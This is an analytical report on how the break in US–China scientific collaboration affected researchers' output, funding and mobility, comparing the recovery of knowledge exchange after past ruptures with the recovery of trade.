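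Some researchers may leave foreign partners off their papers now that funders and lawmakers are looking for foreign co-authors. A cautious professor could reasonably thank a Chinese colleague in the acknowledgements instead, or not mention her. Nobody knows how often this happens, because those involved have a reason not to disclose it. To the extent that it does, the fall in joint papers overstates the loss of contact, though researchers who hide a partnership are also unlikely to recruit students or apply for grants together.

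Other gaps make the ties look closer than they are. An American and a Chinese scientist who are both listed on a particle physics paper with an enormous number of authors count as collaborators even if they have never met. Simon and Wagner note that Chinese scientists increasingly publish in journals based in China, most of which are in Chinese. Western databases cover such journals less fully, so these studies are most likely to leave out the Chinese research that Americans are least likely to read.

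## What happened to scientists whose ties were cut?

Fewer joint papers need not mean worse science. An American biologist who stops working with a laboratory in Wuhan may find an equally good partner in Toronto, and her old partner may find one in Shanghai. To find out whether this happened, several research teams have followed individual scientists for years before and after relations soured.

Much else changed in those years, so a plain before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Researchers instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American life scientists who had written papers with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with others whose foreign collaborators were all in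 other countries. The table shows the average number of citations to the papers that a scientist published in one year.

| | Worked with China | Worked only with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2015–2018 | 383.8 | 114.0 |
| Papers from 2019–2021 | 147.4 | 47.9 |
| Change | −62% | −58% |

Scientists with Chinese partners received an estimated 9 percent fewer citations to their newer papers than they otherwise would have. Those papers averaged 147 citations, compared with about 161 if their citations had fallen at the same rate as the comparison group's. Citations fell by 62 percent for the scientists with Chinese partners and 58 percent for the comparison group, mostly because newer papers have had less time to attract citations.

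The estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the political break. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years. The method also measures only the gap between the groups, so it understates the harm if the comparison group suffered too and overstates it if that group won grants that the others lost.

### American scientists with Chinese partners

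Jia and colleagues followed 35,140 life scientists who had worked with China and 78,086 who had not. The NIH warned universities about foreign support in August 2018, but papers take time to appear, so the researchers treated 2019 as the first affected year. After adjusting for each scientist's earlier record and for Asian heritage, inferred from surnames, they found that scientists with Chinese partners published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to their papers were about 10 percent lower.

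Before the investigations began, scientists with Chinese partners published about twice as many papers a year as the comparison group and drew more than three times as many citations, so their numbers may have had more room to fall. But the estimate hardly changed when Jia and colleagues reweighted the comparison group to match that record, and the two groups' citations had moved in parallel until the investigations.

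Scientists with Chinese ties wrote fewer papers with collaborators in China and did not write enough extra papers with those in other countries to compensate. Citations fell even for their papers without foreign coauthors.

Several findings count against the most obvious rival explanation, the pandemic, which began only a year after the first affected year and during which China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries. The gap opened in 2019, leaving out papers about COVID-19 made no difference, and the losses were larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) also dates the fall in joint US-China papers to 2019, and finds it sharper than the fall in China's joint papers with the European Union. However, papers from 2019 gathered most of their citations during the pandemic, so it had some influence even on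 the early gap.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of them senior. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Others thought they had to choose between federal grants and Chinese colleagues, because any mistake in their paperwork might attract scrutiny. Some had depended on equipment in China, or had recruited their best students through partners there. So small a group can't represent the profession, but their accounts help explain why a new partner in another country might be a poor substitute.

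Wagner and colleagues' 2014 forecast that politics might barely affect cooperation between individuals looks wrong, at least for life scientists.

### Less money, and a change of subject

Scientists with Chinese partners also lost funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,926 scientists in the United States who had worked with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other countries. Those in the first group had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 and had held a grant. From 2019 they received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than their counterparts. Their total funding was about 11 percent lower, so other funders may have made up some of the loss, though the evidence for the 11 percent figure is weaker.

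Scientists with Chinese partners were also more likely to leave research. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others. Li and colleagues found no such gap before 2019, but this is weak evidence that the two groups had been similar. The study included only people who published at least three papers between 2014 and 2018, so few in either group could have dropped out earlier.

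Many scientists responded by changing topics, which Li and colleagues measured by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in earlier work. One example is Gang Chen, a professor charged under the China Initiative, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists with Chinese partners changed topics more than their counterparts, and often before they had won a new grant, so new funding can't be the only reason.

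Among scientists who changed topics, those with Chinese partners received about as much federal funding as their counterparts, but the gap remained among those who kept their old topics. Senior scientists recovered funding by changing topics, while early-career scientists and those of Asian descent did not. In fields such as nanotechnology, particle physics and electronics, scientists who changed topics lost even more.

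Scientists were not randomly assigned to change topics, so those who did may have had more money or better contacts to begin with. Li and colleagues also classed a field as high-risk if many of its scientists had stopped publishing, so it is less surprising that scientists in those fields fared badly. Work on a new topic also tends to attract fewer citations.

### Students and scientists with Chinese names

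*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compares scientists by ethnicity, which a computer program inferred from their names, so a scientist classed as ethnically Chinese may have no partners in China. The paper dates the start of the tensions to 2016, when Donald Trump was campaigning for president, and its data end in 2019, which rules out any effect of the pandemic. The figures here come from the May 2025 revision.

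To study the effect on students, Flynn and colleagues used 129,223 CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post their career histories. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students' likelihood of entering an American doctoral programme fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. About 24 percent of students in the sample studied in the United States, so this was a fall of roughly 15 percent. Among students from the most highly ranked universities, the fall was 5.7 points. The researchers estimate that about 5,760 fewer students from China began American doctorates between 2016 and 2019. Those who did study in the United States became about 4 percent less likely to take their first job there.

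Many of the missing students went to other English-speaking countries, and the likelihood of studying in China did not rise. This supports Minxin Pei's prediction that Chinese students would train in other rich countries, but the data end too soon to test his prediction that they would then often go home.

Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States also did worse. Flynn and colleagues compared 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers with 228,139 others who had similar careers up to 2012. After 2016 the ethnically Chinese researchers published 8 to 11 percent less, depending on the measure, and were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing.

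Names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity. The program will miss a Chinese woman who took an American husband's surname, and the name Chen doesn't show whether someone grew up in Shanghai, Singapore or San Francisco. Random errors of this kind mix the two groups and usually make an effect look smaller than it is. A more serious error is possible because many Chinese researchers share the same few surnames. If a database splits one person's papers between two records, one record can look like a scientist who stopped publishing. But this would distort the result only if such errors became more common after 2016.

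The starting date is harder to defend. A student who began an American doctorate in autumn 2016 had usually applied the previous winter and accepted a place by spring, months before Trump won the election. Papers published in 2016 mostly report even earlier work. If the decline did begin in 2016, something other than campaign rhetoric must explain most of its start. Flynn and colleagues tested two alternatives, that Chinese students were staying at home and that Indian students were taking their places, and found no sign of either. Still, the timing fits Wu, Huang and colleagues' finding that in 2015 American and Chinese cities began to lose their preference for working together.

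### Fear without an investigation

The size of the losses suggests a chilling effect, in which people give up a lawful activity because they fear what might follow. The NIH's letters named roughly 250 scientists, fewer than one in a hundred of the 35,140 whom Jia and colleagues followed. Even if all 250 had stopped publishing, they could not account for most of the 10 percent fall in citations. The losses were also no larger at institutions where the press had reported an investigation.

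Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers who had never had a Chinese co-author, grant or address, or cited a Chinese paper, published about 8 percent less. Their output fell as much as that of researchers with such ties. People with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom probably grew up in America, published about 5 percent less.

Local politics also mattered. The fall in doctoral enrolment came entirely from universities in Republican-leaning states. In application records that Flynn and colleagues obtained from two universities, Chinese applications fell by about a third relative to those from other countries at the university in a Republican-leaning state, but did not fall at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. The sample is tiny, but rejections and visa refusals can't explain the difference, because students apply before either can happen.

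American research teams with ethnically Chinese members became less likely to cite Chinese work, while other American teams did not change how they cited it. It is hard to see a scientific reason for this, but researchers who feared drawing attention might well avoid such citations.

Part of the decline may be due to fewer students arriving from China. Professors born there often recruit Chinese students, so the drop would hurt them more than their colleagues even if they felt safe.

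For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, asking them directly about fear.

- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research.
- 65 percent were worried about collaborating with China.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.
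- 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89 percent nonetheless wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

These figures are probably too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to the Gang Chen case, distributed the questionnaire through its members and Chinese American professional associations. People who felt harmed had more reason to answer, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents also named anti-Asian violence (65 percent) almost as often as government investigations (67 percent) as a reason for feeling unsafe. Such violence rose during the pandemic, so the survey can't show how much of the fear came from policy.

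A survey that Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li ran in 2021 is more informative because it also included non-Chinese scientists. According to Flynn and colleagues, about 51 percent of the Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others. Among scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration early. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common reason, which 61 percent gave, was to distance themselves from Chinese colleagues because of the China Initiative.

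Fear of making mistakes on forms may explain part of the lost funding. Of the scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for such mistakes. Li and colleagues counted only the grants that scientists received, so the 17.5 percent drop they found could partly reflect scientists who didn't apply.

Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later moved to China. Across engineering and computing, mathematics and physical science, and life science, they counted 470 in 2012, 683 in 2015, 1,005 in 2018 and 1,415 in 2021. The number grew by 45 percent, 47 percent and then 41 percent in successive three-year periods, so growth did not accelerate in percentage terms after 2018, although Xie and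 colleagues describe the trend as accelerating. The last increase is still notable because moving to China was difficult during the pandemic.

In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions against China had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. She said the agency was working with universities to repair the relationship.

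### Chinese researchers who lost American partners

Aghion and colleagues studied how the broken partnerships affected researchers in China. They followed 23,662 who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones, and compared them with 17,858 who had relied on European co-authors and had no American ones.

After 2018, the researchers who had relied on Americans found new co-authors as easily as before, but the replacements had weaker citation records. The researchers published almost as many papers, but about 9 percent fewer in the top 5 percent of journals. Citations to their work fell by 6 percent, with both American and Chinese authors citing them less.

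The third of researchers with the most citations before the break lost the most. Their citations fell by about 13 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the middle third. Losses also depended on the American co-authors' role. Researchers whose American co-authors had usually been last authors, and so probably the senior scientists, published 23 percent fewer papers in top journals. Those whose American co-authors had usually been listed in the middle, with the supporting contributors, had no measurable loss.

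We would expect this pattern if a senior colleague's tacit knowledge is the hardest thing to replace. It also suggests that a similar break would harm China less in future, because Chinese scientists lead a growing share of the joint teams.

The citation figures should be read with some caution, because the method requires the two groups' citations to have moved in parallel before 2018, and in Aghion and colleagues' own test they did not. The figures for researchers who relied on American last authors fail the same test. The overall figure for top journals passes, so the 9 percent is more reliable than the 6 percent.

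Estimates of the loss to China as a whole range widely. The 23,662 researchers lost about 355 top-journal papers a year, roughly 1 percent of China's total. That figure is too low for the whole country because many other researchers also lost American partners. Aghion and colleagues therefore assumed that every lost partnership in the country did as much damage as those in their sample. On that assumption, China published about 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 72,000. The implied loss of 12,000 papers is probably too high, since they had chosen their sample for its dependence on Americans, and a researcher with several other foreign partners would adapt more easily.

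China could absorb a loss of either size because its domestic research was improving quickly. In 2018 Chinese papers without foreign co-authors drew about 15 percent fewer citations than the world average for their fields, but by 2024 or 2025 they had reached the average, according to *The Securitization of Science*. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors still drew more, with 72 to 86 percent more citations than average between 2018 and 2022.

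Li and Wang (2024), in *Influence of political tensions on scientific productivity, citation impact, and knowledge combinations*, also studied Chinese researchers with American partners, but estimated a considerably smaller loss than Aghion and colleagues did. Aghion and colleagues attribute the difference to how the study matched scientists on their output just before 2018, which can make a real loss look smaller. In their example, scientists with American partners publish one paper every year, comparison scientists publish one in only half of years, and the policy has no effect. A study that picks comparison scientists who published every year before 2018 has picked people who happened to be unusually productive in that period. Their output then falls back to one paper every two years, so the scientists with American partners seem to have gained from the policy.

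Moxin Li also led the funding study, which matched scientists on their records before the tensions. If that matching had the same flaw, the true loss of federal funding would be greater than 17.5 percent.

### Lost papers and lost discoveries

None of these studies measures discoveries. A student who chose Toronto over Ohio still does research, and the results are just as available to the world. When an agency turns down one scientist, it usually gives the money to another. The world therefore lost less than the sum of the individual losses, and the United States probably lost more than the world did.

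Some estimates of lost papers are also too high. Flynn and colleagues calculated that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States would have published 92,197 more papers between 2016 and 2019 without US-China tensions. They note that this figure treats every paper as having a single author, which is rare in science, so the real number would be much smaller.

Citations come closer to measuring useful work, but they depend on readers' choices as well as a paper's quality. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the affected scientists' papers got worse or others became reluctant to cite them. In the second case, the discoveries still happened, though fewer people may have built on them.

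Aghion and colleagues provide the best evidence that some discoveries came later, or not at all. They counted papers among the 1 percent most cited in their subject and year, where important findings tend to appear. Chinese researchers who had relied on American partners published about 14 percent fewer of these papers, a larger fall than in any other measure of output in the study. Before 2018, the trends for this measure were parallel between these researchers and the comparison group.

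Other losses may not have appeared yet. Several scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to start projects with China, and a project that never starts affects the publication record only years later. The studies of output and citations all end in 2019 or 2021.

### Why the studies disagree about which country lost more

Flynn and colleagues found that losing ties hurt scientists in the United States but not those in China. Aghion and colleagues, who studied a different kind of Chinese scientist, concluded that China probably lost more.

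| | Flynn and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers considered exposed | Those who mostly cited American rather than British papers | Those who mostly wrote with American co-authors |
| Comparison group | Those who mostly cited British papers | Those who mostly wrote with European co-authors |
| Last year of data | 2019 | 2021 |
| Number of papers | 2.4% lower, possibly by chance | 2.4% lower, borderline |
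| Quality of papers | No change when weighted by the journal's impact factor | 9% fewer in top journals |

The studies agree closely on the number of papers but disagree about their quality. Scientists who rely on American research can keep reading American papers after the politics change, but they may lose their American co-authors. Flynn and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that published knowledge kept crossing the border, but it shows little about what happens when people stop working together.

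Chinese teams began to use American work less. The American share of their references fell by 1.4 percentage points after 2016 compared with the British share, and by 3.2 points for recent papers among the most cited 1 percent of their field. Britain is an imperfect comparison because some of the students who avoided America went there instead and may have kept citing British colleagues after returning home. By 2019, citing less American science had not made Chinese researchers noticeably less productive.

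Which American scientists a study compares matters as much. Flynn and colleagues compared ethnic groups, while Jia and colleagues compared people with and without Chinese partners. Jia and colleagues estimated a 10 percent fall in citations, of the same order as the 6 percent that Aghion and colleagues found in China. But the American estimate covers only the life sciences, and the losses in China varied a good deal between fields.

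If the loss per scientist is about the same in both countries, each country's total loss depends on how many of its scientists worked with colleagues in the other. In 2018, about 146,000 researchers in China were working with Americans, compared with 99,000 researchers in the United States working with Chinese colleagues. Three quarters of the joint papers had more than one Chinese author, while half had more than one American. Aghion and colleagues calculate that about 50 percent more research was exposed to the break in China than in the United States. In one sentence of their conclusion, they describe American researchers as apparently unaffected, but this contradicts both their own comparison of the two countries and Jia and colleagues' findings.

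Jia and colleagues' comparison of scientific fields also suggests that both countries lost and that China lost somewhat more. They compared each field's growth in the two countries with its growth in 48 others. A field in which scientists with Chinese partners lost an extra 10 percent of their citations grew about 3 percent less in the United States and about 5 percent less in China. This is a correlation across fields, so something else could have slowed the same fields in both countries.

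Counting people instead of papers changes the answer. The United States lost doctoral students, some of its graduates and some established scientists, and studies of publications record only part of the work they would have done there. China gained some of the established scientists, but most of the students who turned away from the United States did not go to Chinese universities. The clearest gains went to the other English-speaking countries.

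## Is knowledge exchange harder to restore than trade?

Scientists who lost foreign partners after 2018 might work with them again if relations improve, though Tang and colleagues feared that some ties would never return. Several earlier breaks in both fields have ended, which allows a comparison of how long science and trade each took to recover.

The answer depends on the date from which recovery is measured. After 1912, no German delegates attended the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest meeting, until 1928. That was ten years after the First World War ended, but only two years after Allied scientists called off their boycott of German colleagues. The ten-year delay is part of the harm done by the rupture, but the two-year delay is the better measure of how hard exchange is to restore, because it starts when people were free to renew ties.

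### German science after the First World War

Before the First World War, German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, publicly defended the army's killing of Belgian civilians, and the anger this caused continued after the war. Allied scientists founded the International Research Council to organise postwar cooperation and excluded Germany, Austria and their wartime allies. In June 1926 they invited the excluded countries to join, which effectively ended the boycott, although the German academies declined.

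Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the First World War's damage to scientific exchange in several ways, including delays in journal deliveries to Harvard, where librarians stamped each issue on arrival. Before the war, a German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. The delay grew to about 500 days in 1917, was still about 100 days in the early 1920s, and had almost returned to normal by 1927. After 1921, a leading French journal again took its usual three weeks to arrive.

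Germans returned to international conferences on the same timetable. Organisers barred them from every conference in 1919, from about half in 1924 and 1925, and from fewer than 15 percent after 1926. Albert Einstein was the only scientist from Germany invited to the 1924 Solvay Conference, a small meeting of leading physicists, and he stayed away because his German colleagues were not invited. In 1927, 5 of the 30 participants came from the former enemy countries. Germany sent 106 delegates to the 1928 mathematics congress, compared with 70 in 1912.

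Citations recovered more slowly. Iaria and colleagues took 35,126 papers from leading journals and sorted their references to research from the previous five years by country. If an American paper cited two American papers, one British and one German, half of its references were to home research and a quarter to enemy research, a gap of 25 percentage points. The average gap was about 35 points before the war and about 71 around its end. It averaged about 25 points above its prewar level during the boycott and was still about 19 points above it in the years after. Nearly half of the 36-point increase had therefore closed by the late 1920s, and most of that narrowing came before the boycott ended.

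This slow recovery could have causes other than hostility to the other side's work. References to research from before 1914 did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that authors were willing to cite their former enemies but did not know about their recent work. The measure also lags, which explains part of the remaining gap. A paper from 1927 could cite research from 1923, which had reached many libraries months late. Authors in the late 1920s may also have cited their wartime allies a little less, so some of the change could be a general turn towards research from their own countries.

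The lost contact reduced scientific output. American biochemists had relied on leading research from the enemy side, while American biologists had relied on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. The more productive half of all scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. Iaria and colleagues collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. The results held when they left out chemists, the group most involved in making weapons.

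Data on the recovery stop in 1930, three years before a much worse break began. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) reviews studies of the Jewish scientists whom the Nazi government drove out of Germany. Their departure did lasting harm to German science, while American patenting grew strongly in the chemical fields where the exiles had worked. Journals and conferences can resume when a ban ends, but a professor who has built a laboratory abroad has little reason to return.

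### Soviet science after 1991

Soviet scientists had little access to Western colleagues for most of the Cold War, and mathematicians on the two sides developed different subfields. Reading of Western work resumed quickly after the Soviet Union collapsed, which the economists Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin measured by counting translated books. Communist countries had published few translations from Western languages, as Iaria and colleagues note, but the number rose about fourfold after the collapse and soon approached Western rates.

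More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, about 30 percent of them to the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (2012). Ganguli had earlier found that the arrival of Soviet scientists led to more citations of Soviet-era research. That research was already in print, so the arrival of people who knew it seems to have spread it in a way that publication had not. This is some of the best historical evidence that tacit knowledge matters, though the end of the Cold War may also have made Americans more curious about Soviet work.

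Renewed contact did not benefit everyone. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans became less productive when their research overlapped with that of newly arrived Soviet mathematicians. Some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing, and the Americans in these overlapping fields wrote fewer outstanding papers. For American mathematics as a whole, the Soviet arrivals' work roughly made up for the loss.

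Contact with Russia resumed just as its research system was running out of money. The financier George Soros paid emergency grants to more than 28,000 scientists, and Ganguli estimated that the grants raised output and kept some recipients in research. Governments could still restart large projects quickly, and Russia formally joined the International Space Station effort in 1993. But Russia's share of American international papers peaked in 1997, six years after the Soviet collapse, and then fell, even though the US government was funding cooperation. The political barrier was gone by then, so the decline probably reflects the state of Russian science more than the difficulty of rebuilding ties.

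### Trade and science between China and the United States

China and the United States broke off both trade and scientific exchange around 1950 and resumed both in the 1970s, so their history offers the closest comparison of how the two recover. The American embargo lasted until 1971. Chinese goods could then enter the United States, but until 1980 they faced the high tariffs that Congress had set in 1930. That year Washington gave China the rates it charged most countries, and the typical tariff on a Chinese product fell from about 30 to about 8 percent.

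Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, compared American imports from China with imports of the same goods from countries that had not had the same tariff change. Each percentage point off the tariff raised imports from China by about 2.3 percent at first and about 8 percent in the long run. One estimate, which assumes the adjustment follows a smooth curve, puts 90 percent of it within seven years. Another, which lets each year differ, puts half of it within 10 years and 90 percent within 20.

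Trade recovered slowly partly because firms had to pay to enter a new market and learn how to sell there. Alessandria and colleagues found that fear of a reversal was a larger obstacle. The president had to renew the low US tariffs on Chinese goods every year, and Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981, was more openly anti-communist than Jimmy Carter. They estimated from a model that exporters in 1981 behaved as if there were an 81 percent chance of losing the low rates. This fear began to fade in 1986, when China applied to join the international trade system. In a simulation in which exporters believed from the start that the low tariffs would last, trade completed about 90 percent of its growth by 1985, compared with about a third when the fear was included. The published version, *Trade Policy Dynamics* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2025), dates most of the fall in risk to 1986–92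 and finds that the 1980 tariff cut was still affecting trade after 2001.

Alessandria and colleagues infer exporters' fears from slow growth in the goods that stood to lose most if the tariffs went back up, so they could mistake another obstacle for fear. The pattern held when they checked China's exports to other countries, which would also have been slow if Chinese factories were the problem. Their account also fits the experience of Vietnam, which gained ordinary American tariffs in 2002, when a reversal seemed less likely, and whose exports adjusted faster.

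Scientific ties did not obviously recover more slowly than trade. The first Chinese students left for the United States in December 1978, more than a year before the tariff cut. Joint papers grew from 3 in 1978 to 2,594 in 2000, or about 36 percent a year. Between 1994 and 2003, Chinese students earned about 12 percent of American doctorates in physics and nearly 17 percent in biochemistry, according to Ganguli and MacGarvie.

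Some older ties had survived the break through people who had never gone back to China. Ganguli and MacGarvie cite a study of mathematics which found that the new Chinese doctoral students raised the output of American professors of Chinese heritage. A shared language and background could therefore help restart cooperation after almost thirty years. The lapsed-partnership example earlier in this report left out such intermediaries, so it may be too pessimistic.

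However, neither the trade figures nor the paper counts show a return to an earlier level. In 1978 China was building a modern research system and an export industry almost from nothing, so any opening would have produced much of the growth. The early growth rate of joint papers is also misleadingly high because the count started at three.

### Trade after wars and tariffs

Wars provide a larger sample of interrupted trade. Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor (2010) used trade records going back to 1870 and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. They found that war cut trade between enemies by more than 80 percent, and that trade took nearly ten years after the peace to return to normal. German mathematicians stayed away from the international congress for about as long after 1918. But many tariffs and bans were still in force when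 peace came, so trade probably recovers in less than ten years once governments allow it.

Tariffs have done less damage, and trade has sometimes recovered while they were still in place. Goods trade between the United States and China fell by about 15 percent between 2018 and 2019, according to the Census Bureau. By 2022 it was above its 2018 level in dollars, although most of the tariffs remained. Inflation and the pandemic boom in household goods explain some of the recovery, but exporters and importers evidently had the contacts to expand quickly when demand rose.

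Trade has responded weakly to the truces since 2025. Total trade fell by 29 percent that year, and in September 2026 the American trade deficit with China was still close to its 2025 monthly average. The deficit is an imperfect measure of trade, because exports and imports could both have risen without changing it. Tariffs are also still well above their 2024 level, so the truces show how trade responds when governments reduce a barrier but leave traders unsure whether it will rise again.

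### The cases side by side

| Break | Length | Depth | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and Austrian science | 12 years (1914–1926) | No German delegates at mathematics congresses; citation gap 36 points wider | Congresses within 2 years of the boycott's end; nearly half of the citation gap by the late 1920s |
| Soviet science | Most of the Cold War | Few translated Western books; little contact between mathematicians | Translations up fourfold; share of American joint papers peaked after 6 years, then fell |
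| Chinese and American science | About 28 years (1950–1978) | 3 joint papers in 1978 | 2,594 joint papers by 2000; no comparable earlier level |
| Trade between enemies in war | Length of the war | More than 80 percent | Nearly 10 years after the peace |
| US embargo on China | 21 years (1950–1971) | Almost total | 90 percent of the response to the 1980 tariff cut in 7 to 20 years |
| US–China tariffs of 2018–19 | Mostly still in force | About 15 percent | Above the 2018 level by 2022, in dollars |
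| US–China tariffs of 2025 | Partly lifted | 29 percent | None visible by September 2026 |

A rough comparison of the slowest scientific measure with the best-studied trade recovery assumes that a fixed fraction *f* of the remaining gap closes every year. Closing 90 percent of the gap then takes ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − *f*) years. For trade after 1980, the 7-year estimate implies that 28 percent of the remaining gap closed each year, and the 20-year estimate implies 11 percent. The citation gap was about 36 points wider than normal around 1919 and 19 points wider around 1928, which implies about 7 percent a year. At that rate, closing 90 percent of the gap would have taken about 32 years.

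The comparison is unfair to science, because the boycott was in force for most of those nine years, whereas the trade count starts after the tariff cut. It also compares a reading habit with a flow of goods. If the count had used congress attendance, science would appear to have recovered far faster than trade. The difference within science is more informative. Events that an organiser could restart with an invitation came back in a year or two, while the use of foreign research took much longer to recover.

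Other things changed at the same time as these breaks. War damages both science and trade, and the First World War also drew scientists into weapons work. The Soviet collapse removed the barriers to exchange and much of the money for research at once. When trade and science reopen together, as they did between China and the United States, it is hard to tell which one drove the other. American officials in the 1970s expected trained Chinese technicians to help sell American machines, so the student exchange may have contributed to the fast growth in trade.

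The table also leaves out breaks that have not ended, which makes both trade and research ties look easier to restore than they are. The American embargo on Cuba has restricted trade for more than sixty years. Western governments cut research ties with Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024. According to Ganguli and MacGarvie, Russia's joint papers with the United States and the European Union have declined, while those with China and India have begun to increase.

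### Joint research since the China Initiative ended

The Justice Department closed the China Initiative in February 2022, so any rebound should have begun to show by now. But joint American and Chinese papers were still nearly 20 percent below their 2017 level in 2024, roughly the same shortfall Simon and Wagner found two years earlier.

Counts of joint US-China papers differ on when the decline began, which affects what is likely to have caused it. Ganguli and MacGarvie cite an estimate that joint papers peaked in 2020, at 47,118. According to ETO, Japanese government analysts reported a 5 percent drop in 2021, the first in 28 years, while international papers in general rose by 7 percent. Schwaag Serger and Martins (2023) found in *An Age of Disentangled Research* that where American collaboration with China had stagnated or declined, it had generally done so after 2019. If the later dates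 are right, the pandemic is a more likely cause, and the end of the China Initiative is less likely to restore the number of joint papers.

China's other partnerships help separate these explanations. China's joint work with Western countries dipped in 2021 and 2022, according to Clarivate. It has since recovered to its earlier level with Britain, Germany and Australia, but not with Canada or, especially, the United States. The pandemic affected all five countries, so it can't easily explain why joint work with two of them has not recovered. Canada never had a China Initiative, though it has introduced research security rules of its own.

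AI writing tools could also have reduced the need for American partners by giving Chinese scientists another source of help with their English. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) covers 76,338 articles in the journal PLOS ONE by authors whose first language is not English. The odds that they had an English-speaking co-author partly recovered in 2022, then fell again, and by 2025 were 36 percent lower than in 2019. The tools spread during those years, but the study covers only one journal, and the explanation fits poorly with the recovery in China's joint work with Britain.

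Chinese scientists have found other partners. The figures in *The Securitization of Science* imply that China's papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to about 230,000 in 2025. Between 2015 and 2022, the American share of China's international collaborations fell by 15.4 percentage points, according to research that Ganguli and MacGarvie cite. Other Western countries took up about 10 of those points, and India and the Middle East took up the other 5. In critical technologies, Saudi Arabia rose from 46th among China's research partners in 2005 to 8th in 2024, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. Americans who try to resume work with Chinese colleagues may find that those colleagues have already committed their students and grant money to projects with partners in places like Manchester or Riyadh.

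Caroline Wagner, who wrote *The Securitization of Science*, would probably worry less about this. She argues that when governments make collaboration harder, scientists give up the partnerships they valued least, which rested on habit or old training links, and keep those at the frontier of their field. She cites the fact that China's foreign co-authorship fell far less in engineering than in psychology. If she is right, many of the missing partnerships were not worth restoring. Aghion and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because the Chinese scientists with the strongest records lost the most when their American partnerships broke. Their evidence deserves more weight, since they followed individual scientists who had relied on Americans, while Wagner's figures cover whole fields and all of China's foreign partners.

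The lack of a rebound is still weak evidence that the damage is permanent. Nobody can test whether the damage will outlast its causes until those causes are gone, and most of them remain. The China Initiative has ended, but the ban on visas for some Chinese graduate students and the disclosure rules are still in place, and Washington has since added the database ban and the Pentagon's audits. New partnerships also take time to produce published papers, so projects that began in 2023 may only now be reaching print.

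### Which version of the claim the cases support

Knowledge exchange is not always harder to restore than trade. German scientists were back at international conferences within two years of the boycott's end. Chinese students were in American laboratories before Chinese goods got ordinary tariffs, and trade took one or two decades after 1980 to adjust fully.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that exchange is hard to restore once the people who carried it have moved or committed themselves elsewhere. The exiles from Nazi Germany are the clearest example, and the émigrés from the Soviet Union show how much knowledge such people can take with them. For the United States and China, the equivalent loss would be students who trained in Toronto instead of Ohio, or laboratories that now work with Europeans. But trade can also move, as when a factory relocates to Vietnam, and no study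 cited here measures which of the two is more likely to come back. The slow return of citations in the 1920s is some evidence that science recovers more slowly than trade, but it is a single case from a period when journals crossed the Atlantic by ship.

The speed of recovery after 1980 depended heavily on whether exporters trusted the opening, and scientists have at least as much reason to be cautious. In 2024 the House voted to recreate the China Initiative, and in 2026 officials and lawmakers drafted three wider bans on joint work. The studies of joint research do not separate the effect of existing rules from the fear of future ones, so the size of that fear's effect is a guess. But a professor deciding whether to commit five years to a partnership that the next administration might forbid faces much the same uncertainty as a Chinese exporter did in 1981.

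## Does restricting exchange protect American security?

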